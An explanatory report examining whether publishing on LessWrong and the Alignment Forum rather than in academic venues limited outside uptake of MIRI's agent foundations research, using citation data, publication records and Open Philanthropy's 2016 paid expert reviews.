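# How publishing on forums or in academic venues affected the spread of alignment theory

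## Agent theory, its forums and the academic audiences it might have reached

Agent foundations research seeks mathematical and philosophical accounts of ideal reasoning, decision and goal-directedness, in the hope of helping people align advanced AI with its developers' intentions. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, proposed the program and have done most of the work on it. Much of that work first appeared as posts on the websites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Few researchers outside the network that produced it have used, extended or seriously criticized it. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, observed that none of the related academic disciplines had embraced or fully evaluated it. Possible causes include the choice of websites, the way the researchers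 wrote, the questions they chose and the scarcity of academic co-authors.

One question in agent theory is how a reasoner should bet on an unproved theorem. Standard probability theory spreads belief over the logically possible ways the world could be. A statement that follows from the axioms is true in all of them, so the theory requires giving it a probability of 1. But a mathematician quoting odds on Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990, four years before Andrew Wiles completed his proof, could reasonably have been less than certain. Kenneth Ribet had shown in 1986 that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves that number theorists took seriously, and this was a reason for more confidence even though it added nothing to the axioms.

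Researchers call this logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about statements that logic determines to be true or false, when nobody has yet worked out which. In a 2016 account of a grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on risks from AI, described the task as assigning reasonable probabilities to logical statements that require too much computation to verify. Logical induction, MIRI's main answer, dates from the same year. Outside MIRI, the problem is relevant to logicians, probabilists, computer scientists who study what a reasoner can do in limited time, and philosophers, whose formal models of belief tend to assume that everyone knows all of logic.

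The rest of the program is similar. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists logical uncertainty alongside realistic world-models (how an agent should represent a world that contains the agent itself), decision theory, and "Vingean reflection" (how an agent can reason about a successor more intelligent than it is). As Rice and Manheim explain, these topics all aim to drop two convenient assumptions of the usual formal models: that an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs, and that it interacts with its environment only through clean, known input and output channels.

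### Where the work appeared

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By Open Philanthropy's account, it spent several years mainly explaining the problems of AI safety to the public and to influential thinkers, then turned to technical research in 2013, when it took its present name. Two places for discussing the theory already existed: a closed email group on decision theory and LessWrong, a group blog that the *LessWrong FAQ* describes as a community dedicated to improving its members' reasoning and decision-making. MIRI then presented its program in a form outsiders could read. Its page for the agenda offers an overview paper, six supporting papers and an annotated bibliography current to January 2015.

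In March of that year, MIRI opened a dedicated website to the public after several months of private use, announcing it in *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015). The posts it advertised included "Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality" and "An implementation of modal UDT". A logician would recognize modal fixed points, but a reader had to have followed the email group or LessWrong to know that UDT stands for updateless decision theory. Many of the early users had done so, as Patrick LaVictoire noted in *Welcome new contributors* (2015). He also ruled out general mathematical logic, general advances in machine learning, general philosophy of mind and "non-technical philosophizing", unless someone applied them directly to MIRI's problems. The rule kept a small forum focused, but it also excluded most of what would have given an academic logician, computer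 scientist or philosopher a reason to visit.

The Alignment Forum superseded this site in 2018, with a beta version in July and an official launch on 29 October, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. The LessWrong team built and still runs it. The forum's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* (2021), reports several hundred contributors, about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments in the first three years. It also contains the fullest argument for choosing a forum over journals. The team wrote that journals and conferences might once have been the best way to get researchers talking, but that a well-designed website now offers immediate publication, easy linking and a distributed rating of quality, which the team called "peer review", in quotation marks. The team intended the forum to be the field's archive and library as well as its meeting place.

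MIRI's output was never limited to forum-first publication, in which an idea appears as a post on one of these sites whether or not a paper follows. When Open Philanthropy asked the institute in 2016 for noteworthy results from the previous eighteen months, MIRI sent five. One had appeared in the proceedings of a conference on interactive theorem proving, two were preprints, one was an unpublished draft, and one had not yet been written up. Most of these results don't fit a simple division between forum and academic publication, since a preprint or draft may have had no more peer review than a forum post.

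Refereed venues for such work were scarce for most of this period but are less scarce now. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave alignment its own track at its 2025 conference, and the track takes up 586 pages of the proceedings (AAAI, 2025). The first issue of *Proceedings of ILIAD* contains nine workshop papers from a 2024 conference on theoretical alignment research in Berkeley (Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel, 2025). A full journal, *The Alignment Journal*, is now starting. Its managing editors announced in September 2026 that they had begun to invite selected submissions and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. The journal's scope includes agent foundations, and its senior editors include Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate, and Benjamin Van Roy, a professor at Stanford.

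### Posts, preprints and refereed papers

Members of the Alignment Forum can publish posts there without anyone's approval. According to the LessWrong team's *Welcome and FAQ*, the forum has only 50 to 100 members and will not grow quickly. Everyone else can post on LessWrong and hope that a member or administrator promotes the post to the Alignment Forum. Since August 2021, they can also submit it to the forum directly and wait a few days for a decision. The FAQ also explains that every post and comment on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong. MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) explains that this design was meant to let established researchers hold "high-context" discussions while newcomers could still take part and prove themselves.

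Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and an author's accumulated votes make up a score called karma, which gives the author's own votes more weight. Under the rules in the AI Alignment Forum's *Vote Strength*, an ordinary vote counts for one point if the voter has no karma and for two if the voter has 1,000. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum keep separate scores. The Alignment Forum's administrators are likely to offer membership only after several existing members are excited by a person's work, and they say plainly that the bar is higher than working on alignment professionally. A professor of logic who came across a post in her own specialty could comment on the LessWrong copy at once, but her vote would carry the minimum weight and her comment would reach the Alignment Forum only if an insider moved it there. Karma and membership both depend on standing within the community, and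 standing acquired elsewhere counts only if a member happens to know of it.

A preprint is a paper that its author makes public without peer review, usually on the arXiv repository. Moderators there check that its subject and form are suitable, but not that it is correct. A first-time author may also need an endorsement from someone who has already posted. Readers can't vote or comment on the paper there, but the author gets a stable, dated record in the format that academics already search and cite. Moderators rejected at least one technical forum post, on neural networks, because it was a blog post.

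A refereed paper goes through one more stage, in which an editor sends the manuscript to specialists, they report on it, the author revises, and the editor accepts or rejects it. According to Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel, this process ideally makes somebody carefully read a manuscript that everyone might otherwise have skimmed, and makes the author compare the work with the existing literature. On an ideal forum, they say, comments arrive in hours or days instead of the months that referee reports take, the comments come from whoever is most interested, and the author can keep the text up to date.

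Opinions differ on how far comments can replace referees. *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong post, urged alignment researchers to publish in academic venues. One commenter, who had just moved from neuroscience to writing on the site, thought its structure far superior to a journal's because experts discuss blog posts in the open but journal articles in private. *An Alignment Journal* (2026), by the new journal's founders, is more critical. It grants that a few online papers get close scrutiny, but finds the feedback very uneven, with expert review often missing for all except the most popular work. Both views can be right, since a forum may well produce more analysis per week than a journal and still distribute it unevenly. Commenters also come from a group that shares most of the author's reading, so if specialists in another field have known a lemma for thirty years, a referee from that field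 is the person most likely to point it out.

### What mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers look for

Mathematicians expect a new theorem with a complete proof and a reason to care about it, usually a connection to problems that other mathematicians already have. Theoretical computer scientists want much the same, with more emphasis on algorithms, bounds and the computing resources a procedure needs. Their conferences also limit how much of a paper referees must read. Algorithmic Learning Theory's *Submission instructions* for its current round set no page limit and ask for all proofs, but warn that referees may stop reading after twelve pages, so the main contributions have to be clear by then. Machine learning researchers usually judge work by measured performance. The founders of the Alignment Journal said they were targeting work that deserves more rigor than a blog post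 gets but does not suit a machine learning conference, for instance because it does not improve a score on an accepted benchmark.

Philosophers put less weight on proof. They expect an author to say which existing positions an argument bears on and to answer their defenders' likely objections. Agent foundations started largely outside the discipline's existing debate. Academic decision theorists, as Rice and Manheim point out, typically compare causal decision theory (choose the act with the best effects) with evidential decision theory (choose the act that would be the best news), whereas the MIRI program worked almost entirely on a newer theory, functional decision theory.

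Much of the theory fits neither of these standards well because its typical product is a framework, a set of definitions and results that its author proposes as a general way to describe agents or their reasoning. The theorems can be correct and fairly easy, but no proof can settle the main claim, that these are the right definitions. A mathematician may find too little mathematics in it and a philosopher too little argument. Riedel, one of the new journal's managing editors, saw the same difficulty. He wrote that it is risky for a new technical journal to mix mathematical papers with fields whose criteria are less objective, and that even a slight perception of softness could do harm, although he conceded that importance is subjective in pure mathematics too.

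Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel report that some academics find alignment work sloppy, uninformed by earlier literature and prone to reinventing existing ideas, while some alignment researchers find academic work slow, incremental and credentialist. The two authors see substantial truth in many of these complaints.

### Three ways to be illegible

Work is legible if a specialist outside the community that wrote it can find it, follow it and judge it. People who call forum posts illegible often don't say whether the posts are hard to find, follow or judge, and these problems have different remedies.

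Specialists search databases using their own field's terms and follow citations from papers they know, so they may never find a forum post that uses other terms and that no paper cites. An indexed copy largely solves this problem, so Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel promised that Google Scholar would index every paper in their proceedings.

An academic who found this work might still be unable to follow it, because it was written for readers who knew years of earlier discussion. Even willing newcomers had this trouble. One reader of the Alignment Forum's FAQ recalled starting in late 2021 with the first item on its reading list, an illustrated version of *Embedded Agency*, the 2018 series in which two MIRI researchers restated their program for a wider audience. The reader found it a confusing introduction but came to value it later. This was only one person's experience, as the reader acknowledged,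 but the series was the accessible version of the program. Uploading the same text to arXiv would not have made it easier to follow.

A specialist can also follow every line of a result and still be unable to say whether the work is any good. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that MIRI's work did not always fall within any academic subfield, so few people clearly had the right context to evaluate it. They could find only one outside reviewer for one of the five results. One reason for the difficulty is that a result's value depends on its purpose, and a referee who doesn't know the purpose can check little beyond the proof. Rice and Manheim found four different arguments for why such research would make AI safer, ranging from the modest claim that it has some incidental use to the claim that it will yield a theory precise enough to predict how any given AI system will behave. Proponents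 had sometimes used more than one of these arguments, or had been ambiguous about which they meant.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

If *venue* is the cause, the text was good enough but was published in the wrong place. The same content should spread among outsiders once it appears as a preprint or a refereed paper, even with little rewriting and no new authors, while comparable work that stayed on the forums should not.

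If the way agent theory was written explains how far it spread, moving a text from a forum to an academic venue should change little. Preprints and even refereed papers written in the forum's idiom should also fail with outside readers. Those readers should start to take up an idea when somebody restates it in the vocabulary of an existing field, wherever the restatement appears, and a clear explanation on a personal website should do better than an obscure paper.

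If the obstacle is instead the subject matter, because academics do not face agent theory's problems or do not think them tractable, then even clear papers in good venues would go unread. Academics would also take up questions already studied in some discipline, such as how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, more readily than questions that arise only for someone worried about superintelligent machines.

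The remaining possible explanation is personal connections. Academics learn of new work through colleagues, seminars, supervisors and students. If so, uptake should depend on having academic co-authors and appear first among the people around them. Of two equally clear papers on the same topic, one co-written by a professor should be taken up more.

In practice the four factors are hard to separate. An academic co-author usually knows the literature, rewrites the introduction and picks the journal, so adding one changes the people, the writing and the venue at once. Venue also has an indirect effect, because referees make authors revise. A defender of the venue explanation can fairly count those revisions in its favor, since a forum would not have demanded them, but anyone who claims that a PDF on arXiv would have been enough has to leave them out.

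Any simple comparison of papers with posts also has a selection problem. Rice and Manheim's own paper grew out of a forum post that Rice thought had taken under 20 hours to write, not counting the reading behind it, and the two of them spent roughly 110 to 150 more hours turning it into a paper. Authors will spend that much time only on the work that is most finished and that they think is best, so papers would draw more attention than posts even if venue made no difference.

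A small invented example shows the size of the possible error. Take 100 ideas, of which 20 are mature and would each draw ten outside citations in any venue, while the other 80 would each draw one. If the authors turn exactly the mature 20 into papers, the papers average ten citations and the posts one. The comparison suggests a tenfold advantage for papers, and the true effect of venue is zero. More generally, if *v* is the true effect of venue and *m* the effect of one unit of maturity, and if the two simply add up, then

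observed gap = *v* + *m* × (average maturity of papers − average maturity of posts).

Citation counts give the left-hand side. Nobody has measured maturity, so nobody can subtract the last term.

Besides favoring mature work, authors tend to turn forum posts into papers when they resemble what some journal already publishes, so the papers also differ from other posts in subject matter. The authors who do this often want academic careers and have academic friends. All of this inflates the apparent effect of venue. However, a paper published several years after a post has had less time to collect citations, and some readers will keep citing the post, which biases the comparison in the other direction.

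Better evidence comes from cases in which one factor changes and the others stay nearly the same. Comparing a post with a paper that has the same authors and almost the same words tests the effect of venue. Comparing two papers in which the same authors explain the same theory to the same academic readership tests the effect of the writing. Experts who are paid to read a paper have certainly found it, so where it was published cannot explain what they fail to see in it.

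## What citation counts and publication records show

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, is MIRI's main paper on logical uncertainty. Longterm Wiki, a website that catalogs work on AI risk, rates the paper's importance at 85 out of 100 on its *Logical Inductors* page. In the spring of 2026, the page also listed 39 citations for the paper and classed one of them as influential. The paper had been public for nine and a half years by then, so it had averaged about four citations a year.

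Four citations a year looks low for a result with such a high rating, but the figure is rough. Longterm Wiki does not name the index it used. It was probably Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for papers, which also reports influential citations separately. Google Scholar usually gives higher totals because it also counts theses, drafts and other documents it finds on the web. Comparing Longterm Wiki's 39 for one framework with a Google Scholar total for another would therefore partly measure the difference between the two indexes. A fair ranking needs every count to come from the same index on the same day. Dates, venues and authors are easier to establish, and they are evidence against some of the simpler explanations of why the theory spread so little.

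### Where seven works appeared

Six of the seven works below came from MIRI researchers, one of them written with a philosopher. The seventh, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), came from a university laboratory and serves as a benchmark. It models alignment as a game in which a robot must help a human without knowing at first what the human wants. Two of the MIRI works, the preprint *Functional Decision Theory* and Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus*, concern functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure.

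| Work | First public version | Academic outlet | University co-author |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | 2016 | Refereed, NeurIPS 2016 | All four authors, at Berkeley |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 2016 | Preprint | None |
| *Logical Induction* | 2016 | Preprint, with a refereed short version in 2017 | None |
| *Functional Decision Theory* | 2017 | Preprint | None |
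| *Cheating Death in Damascus* | 2017 or earlier | Refereed, *The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020 | Levinstein |
| *Embedded Agency* | 2018, as forum posts | Preprint, 2019 | None |
| *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* | 2021 | Preprint | None |

All six MIRI works appeared at least as preprints, and two passed peer review at least in part. The table includes only works with bibliographic records, so it leaves out posts that never became papers and makes the program look more academic than it was.

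*Logical Induction* had about as much academic exposure as a preprint can get. It appeared on arXiv in September 2016 and, in the same year, on the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, an archive where complexity theorists circulate new results. A fifteen-page version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), followed in July 2017 in the refereed proceedings of Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, a conference for logicians, economists, computer scientists and philosophers who study knowledge and belief. Its title replaced MIRI's own coinage with a variant of a term that epistemologists already knew. If publishing in the wrong place had been the main obstacle, this result should have overcome it. Its four citations a year suggest that it didn't spread very far, although the total could also be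 low because few people work on the problem.

Scott Garrabrant's other publications show where one author published his work on alignment and on mathematics. According to the computer science bibliography dblp, he and the mathematician Igor Pak published "Permutation patterns are hard to count" in 2016 at SODA, a leading conference on algorithms. That year, the proceedings of the conference on Artificial General Intelligence included his paper on logical uncertainty, while two more papers from the MIRI program, "Uniform Coherence" and the one on unbounded delays, were released as preprints. From 2018 on, the bibliographic page *Scott Garrabrant* lists five papers on agents and alignment, all preprints, and one journal article, on the combinatorics problem of counting linear extensions.

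Garrabrant clearly knew how to write for referees, so inexperience with academic publishing is a poor explanation for the preprints. He and his colleagues may have found no suitable venue, or they may have thought that submitting the work was not worth the months it would take. His combinatorics work had the advantage of being in an established field, and his SODA paper also had an academic co-author.

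Publication records don't show whether a preprint was rejected or never submitted, because they list only acceptances. A philosophy journal rejected *Functional Decision Theory* after at least one round of revisions, as its referee Schwarz disclosed in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. Referees usually keep such information confidential, and without his post, readers of the publication record would probably have assumed that the authors weren't interested in journals.

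For part of the period, MIRI also kept its work out of both journals and forums. Riedel and Deibel (2020) noted in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* that MIRI by default no longer published its research. Apart from some blog posts, the only MIRI work they had for 2020 was papers published that year that had come out as preprints years before, such as *Cheating Death in Damascus*. A thin record around that date is therefore partly a result of secrecy rather than the choice between LessWrong and a journal.

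*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is of limited use as a benchmark. It came out in the same year as *Logical Induction*, but it appeared at a large machine learning conference, its four authors were at a well-known computer science department, and it used the vocabulary of reinforcement learning to address a question that many people in that field could take up with their existing tools. Each of the four explanations (venue, writing, subject matter and personal connections) predicts that it would draw more citations, so a large gap between the two papers would fit all of them equally well.

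### What a citation total leaves out

A forum post can influence many researchers and still have a citation count of zero. In the discussion under the announcement of their database, Riedel and Deibel reported that 161 of its 358 web items were forum posts: 106 from the Alignment Forum, 38 from LessWrong and 17 from the EA Forum. Google Scholar collects no citations for such posts, so they thought comments and upvotes would be useful for finding the notable ones. Readers could use these numbers to compare posts, but votes from users with more karma count for more, so the totals mostly reflect esteem within the community and are of little use for judging what anyone outside it thought.

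Academics sometimes cite forum posts in ways that citation indexes handle badly. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) cites an Alignment Forum post on "outer" and "inner" misalignment but lists the forum as the author, so a database that matches names would not credit the person who wrote the post. Ideas can also spread without any citation, because people can use a term without knowing which paper it came from. The 114 terms that Roytburg and Miller used to find papers on AI safety include "corrigibility", which MIRI researchers introduced to the field to mean an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

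Older papers have had longer to collect citations, and dividing by years corrects for this only if everyone agrees on which date to count from. Riedel and Deibel dated a preprint by its first appearance but changed the date once a journal published it, and they warned that this makes some papers look unusually successful for their age. Suppose a paper comes out as a preprint in 2017 and in a journal in 2020, and has 40 citations by 2025. That is eight citations a year counting from the journal date, but five counting from the preprint date. For *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which had a gap of at least three years, the choice of date would matter as much as many of the differences that a comparison of frameworks is meant to detect.

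The size of the field probably matters more than any of this. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, mostly on machine learning and language processing, over about six years. If one in a thousand of those papers cited a given work, it would gain about 100 citations, two and a half times the total for *Logical Induction*, and still be unknown to nearly everyone in the field. Riedel and Deibel saw the same effect within AI safety, where papers that border on topics such as autonomous vehicles or neural network interpretability have wider audiences and can dominate a ranking.

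Bibliometricians usually correct for field size by dividing a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field, year and type:

normalized citations = citations of the paper ÷ average citations of comparable papers.

Whether an agent foundations paper counts as highly cited depends largely on the field it is compared with. *Logical Induction* has 39 citations, which would be three times the average if comparable papers in mathematical logic averaged 13, but half the average if comparable papers in machine learning averaged 78. Both averages are invented, but either field is a plausible comparison because the paper's theorems are aimed at logicians and its purpose at AI researchers.

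A citation total also counts every citation equally, whether the citing paper builds a new theorem on a result or lists it among eight papers to show that a problem exists. Only the first kind of citation uses the work in the sense that matters here. Longterm Wiki classed one of 39 citations as influential, which suggests that most of the others were of the second kind. This is weak evidence, however, because the label probably came from an automatic classifier, and such classifiers mark only a small share of most papers' citations as influential.

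Citations of one work can be split across several records. *Logical Induction* has one record on arXiv and another in the complexity archive, and the refereed version has a different title. An index that treats these as separate works will give each too low a total. Automatic matching can also mix up different papers. This sometimes happened with the software that Riedel and Deibel used to collect counts from Google Scholar, and they had to correct those entries by hand.

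### The outside share

Even a perfect total would not reveal who did the citing. Thirty-nine citations from MIRI staff and their collaborators would mean that the work had hardly spread, whereas 39 from logicians who had never visited LessWrong would mean a modest success. A better measure is the outside share:

outside share = citing papers with no author from the originating network ÷ all citing papers.

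The share of citations from outside the network depends heavily on how the network is defined. In an invented example, 39 papers cite a framework. Twenty have an author at MIRI, nine have no MIRI author but come from people who post regularly on the Alignment Forum, and ten come from elsewhere. If the network is MIRI alone, the outside share is 19/39, or 49 percent. If it includes the forum's regulars, the share falls to 10/39, or 26 percent. The wider definition suits this report's question better, since the regulars would have met the framework on the forum anyway, but it is harder to apply. A university academic with a LessWrong account could be counted either way. With so few papers, moving four of them into or out of the network changes the share by ten percentage points.

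The definition also misclassifies one important kind of success. If a professor reads a MIRI result, gets in touch and writes a paper on it with a MIRI researcher, the paper counts as inside, even though a specialist from another discipline has committed to the work enough to help write a paper on it. A citation of *Functional Decision Theory* in *Cheating Death in Damascus* would count as inside because Soares co-wrote both papers, even though Levinstein also co-wrote the second. If such theory reaches academics through personal connections, the outside share will exclude the first step and count only the later ones.

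The published totals aren't enough to calculate the share of citations from outside the alignment field for any of the seven works. Longterm Wiki gives a count of 39 for *Logical Induction* but doesn't list the citing papers, and Riedel and Deibel collected totals from Google Scholar without the citing papers or the dates of the citations. Somebody would have to decide what counts as outside, then list the citing papers and look up every author. For a work with 39 citations, this would take a day or two. It would also be worth reading the passages in which the outside papers cite the work, because a 50 percent share consisting only of passing mentions matters less than a 10 percent share that includes one serious extension or refutation.

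### Studies of the wider literature

Three bibliographic studies cover AI safety or alignment as a whole. None has separate citation figures for agent foundations, but each includes some information on where such work appears or who writes it.

The oldest of these sources is the database that Riedel and Deibel released in December 2020 to help donors assess research organizations and to give later scholars a bibliography to build on. It covers research on the safety of "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale. They aimed for near-complete coverage only of work that safety-focused organizations had produced since 2016 in traditional formats, which came to roughly 360 items. These formats include preprints and institutional reports as well as refereed papers, so the database mainly separates papers from web content, not reviewed from unreviewed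 work. Coverage was patchier for other work, such as blog posts and older papers, which makes up about 570 further items. Riedel and Deibel put agent foundations, decision theory and logical uncertainty in the same category, technical safety, as subjects as different as robustness and verification.

Riedel and Deibel counted 73 technical papers from the safety organizations in 2019 and 50 in 2020. With papers from all other organizations added, the fall was much smaller, from 92 to 82. When they included web content, the total rose from 125 to 161. Whether research on technical safety grew or shrank that year therefore depended on whether blog posts counted as research. They cautioned that a typical post is a smaller piece of work than a typical paper, that they had gathered the posts haphazardly, and that the pandemic or late reporting by the organizations might account for some of the missing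 papers. They mentioned a move from papers to posts as one possibility but drew no conclusion.

Their rule for including papers also limits what the database can show about outside uptake. They included only papers motivated by concern about transformative AI, and left out any that the authors would probably have written without that concern. The rule makes sense for donors, but it excludes some of the clearest evidence that the theory has reached other disciplines. For example, if a logician extended *Logical Induction* because she found the mathematics interesting, her paper would not be in the database.

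In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) compared the Alignment Forum with arXiv. Their collection included 2,138 posts from the forum and 707 arXiv papers. They used an algorithm to group the texts by similarity, without specifying subfields in advance, and distinguished five clusters. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. They also found that the field was growing quickly and that several subfields were developing in parallel. Researchers were sharing ideas across many media for speed, which had made the field opaque to young researchers who wanted to enter it.

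Comparing forum posts with arXiv papers therefore also means comparing theory with experiments. Machine learning researchers, who make up most of the potential readership, would probably cite the experiments more even if every text had appeared in the same place. The forums may still be partly responsible for the difference, since theorists may have become used to publishing less finished work there, and their papers may be worse as a result. The first study ends in 2020 and the second in mid-2022, before the alignment track, the workshop proceedings and the journal gave theorists more refereed places to publish.

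Roytburg and Miller asked how far research on AI safety and research on AI ethics, which covers issues such as bias, fairness and accountability, have become separate communities. They studied co-authorship rather than citations, which they considered a noisy, imperfect sign of how other researchers receive a work. They searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 by keyword, then used a language model to judge whether each paper belonged, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labeled authors as safety, ethics or mixed according to the keywords in their papers. Their co-authorship network included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

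The study's headline result is that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within one community. Safety researchers had 73.5 percent of their collaborations with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2 percent of theirs with other ethics researchers. Since 51 percent of the authors in the network were mixed, the 83.1 percent probably leaves out ties to mixed authors, so the two lower figures are safer to quote. A second test found that 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher could be linked through a chain of at most five co-authorships, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled at random. The two groups are further apart than chance would make them, but not by a huge margin.

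Roytburg and Miller also stressed how few people connect the safety and ethics communities. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two communities. But the figure was still 52.9 percent when the community labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration has little to do with safety and ethics in particular. In any network with a few very prolific authors, many of the shortest paths run through them.

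The study is at best an analogy for agent foundations. It suggests that researchers can remain in largely separate circles even when they publish at the same conferences, in the same format and under the same kind of peer review, which fits the explanation based on personal connections. But ethics researchers also disagree with safety researchers about which harms matter most, and mathematicians have no such dispute with MIRI. Roytburg and Miller did not study links to mathematics or philosophy, and they left out preprints that had not reached a conference. None of the seven works in the table could have entered their data. Five appeared as preprints, in a journal or at a conference outside the twelve they studied, and one was still only a preprint in 2021. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* was the only one from a conference on their list, and it came out four years too early.

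## What outside experts said when they were paid to read the papers

In 2016, Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years. Before deciding, it paid academics to read some of MIRI's recent results. This is the closest thing to an experiment on how outsiders respond to agent foundations work after reading it.

MIRI submitted five results, four on logical uncertainty and one on how a system can reason about computations like its own. Open Philanthropy hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Four AI researchers who already advised it also took part: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. The outside reviewers did not see logical induction, because MIRI had asked for confidentiality and had not yet written it up. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer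 for AI risk, heard a presentation of it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's program, and the advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, five by outsiders and four by advisers, of the three papers that were already public. Open Philanthropy asked the outsiders to judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and what they added to the understanding of reasoning under deductive limits. It asked only the advisers to judge whether the work would reduce the risk from AI. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reproduces the email in which Open Philanthropy explained this division to Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director.

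The review had obvious weaknesses as an experiment. The reviewers knew whose work they were reading, and Open Philanthropy did not mix in comparable papers from universities. All the professors were computer scientists, so their reviews are a poor guide to what mathematicians or philosophers would have thought.

### The verdict and the grant

Reviewers in both groups found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", according to Open Philanthropy's summary. When Open Philanthropy's staff asked how much work the papers represented in total, the advisers said it was roughly what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They considered the lack of a supervisor important because they expected a supervised student to be substantially more productive.

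The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for making AI safe. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, was the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy's staff acknowledged that he might understand the case for the research better than the others did.

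Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. The larger grant would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy's staff were unsure of their assessment and wanted to support a greater variety of approaches. They also credited MIRI with having described the problem of aligning AI with human values in detail by 2001, when hardly anyone else was discussing it. They therefore made the grant for reasons other than the papers. Their reservations included MIRI's limited contact with mainstream academia and its idiosyncratic, undiplomatic way of communicating, which they believed had often made AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. If the staff were right, some academics thought poorly of the program before reading any of its mathematics.

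### The paper that impressed its reviewer

The clear exception was "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" (2015), by Benja Fallenstein of MIRI and Ramana Kumar. HOL is a formal logic in which computers can check mathematical proofs, and Kumar was a major contributor to the software for it.

Suppose a program may install a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe, and each later version must do the same. Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that a consistent logic strong enough for this task cannot prove its own consistency, so the program has trouble justifying trust in proofs that use its own logic. It can trust proofs in a slightly weaker logic. Fallenstein and Kumar measured a logic's strength by how many inaccessible cardinals (sets so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove they exist) it assumes. They showed that if *n* of these are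 enough to prove a formula inside HOL's model of itself, the formula is true as long as *n* + 1 exist. A program that assumed ten could therefore trust a successor that assumed nine, which could trust one that assumed eight, and so on until none were left. Fallenstein and Kumar also wrote code that generates the required theorems.

According to Open Philanthropy's compilation, the outside reviewer knew of no earlier system that could support such a tower of any chosen depth in a general-purpose logic. The reviewer called the results an important milestone and the paper exceptionally well written, and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer also criticized the work because Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on an actual self-updating program and did not seem to have built a proof checker that ran inside HOL,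 which the intended application would need.

This paper differed from the others in every way that might explain its good review. Referees had accepted it for a specialist conference, one of its authors belonged to the field, its topic was one that people who build proof checkers already studied, and it said very little about AI. The review therefore can't show which of the four explanations is right. It does show, though only from a single case, that a connection with MIRI did not by itself prevent a favorable judgment.

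An outside specialist liked this paper best, but the funder's two advisers who reviewed it were less enthusiastic. Both said they weren't well qualified to judge the technical side. One thought it about as promising as other AI safety research. The other considered it less promising than usual, because future AI systems would probably reason by rules of thumb and use logic only occasionally.

### What the reviewers objected to

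The other two papers with published reviews were about logical uncertainty. "Uniform Coherence", which Garrabrant and three colleagues later renamed "Inductive Coherence", describes a program that takes a mathematical formula and a number *n* and returns a probability, which it refines as *n* grows. The paper proposes conditions that these probabilities should meet and gives an algorithm that meets them. One reviewer explained the aim with the 10^100th digit of π. Nobody knows this digit, so a sensible reasoner should assign a probability of about 1/10 to the digit being 7, and the probabilities for all ten digits should add up to 1.

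The paper on unbounded delays, by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, belongs to online learning, the study of forecasters that predict a series of outcomes and learn from the results. Here the outcomes stand for the answers to ever longer computations, so the forecaster waits longer and longer to see them. Without further assumptions, no forecaster can be sure of keeping up with the best one in a given group. A reviewer gave a quick argument for this. If the *n*th outcome arrives exp(*n*) steps late, a forecaster has seen only about log *T* outcomes by step *T*, or about 13 after a million steps. The paper also gives an algorithm whose predictions eventually match those of an optimal forecaster, provided that the group contains such a forecaster and the penalty for errors has a particular mathematical shape.

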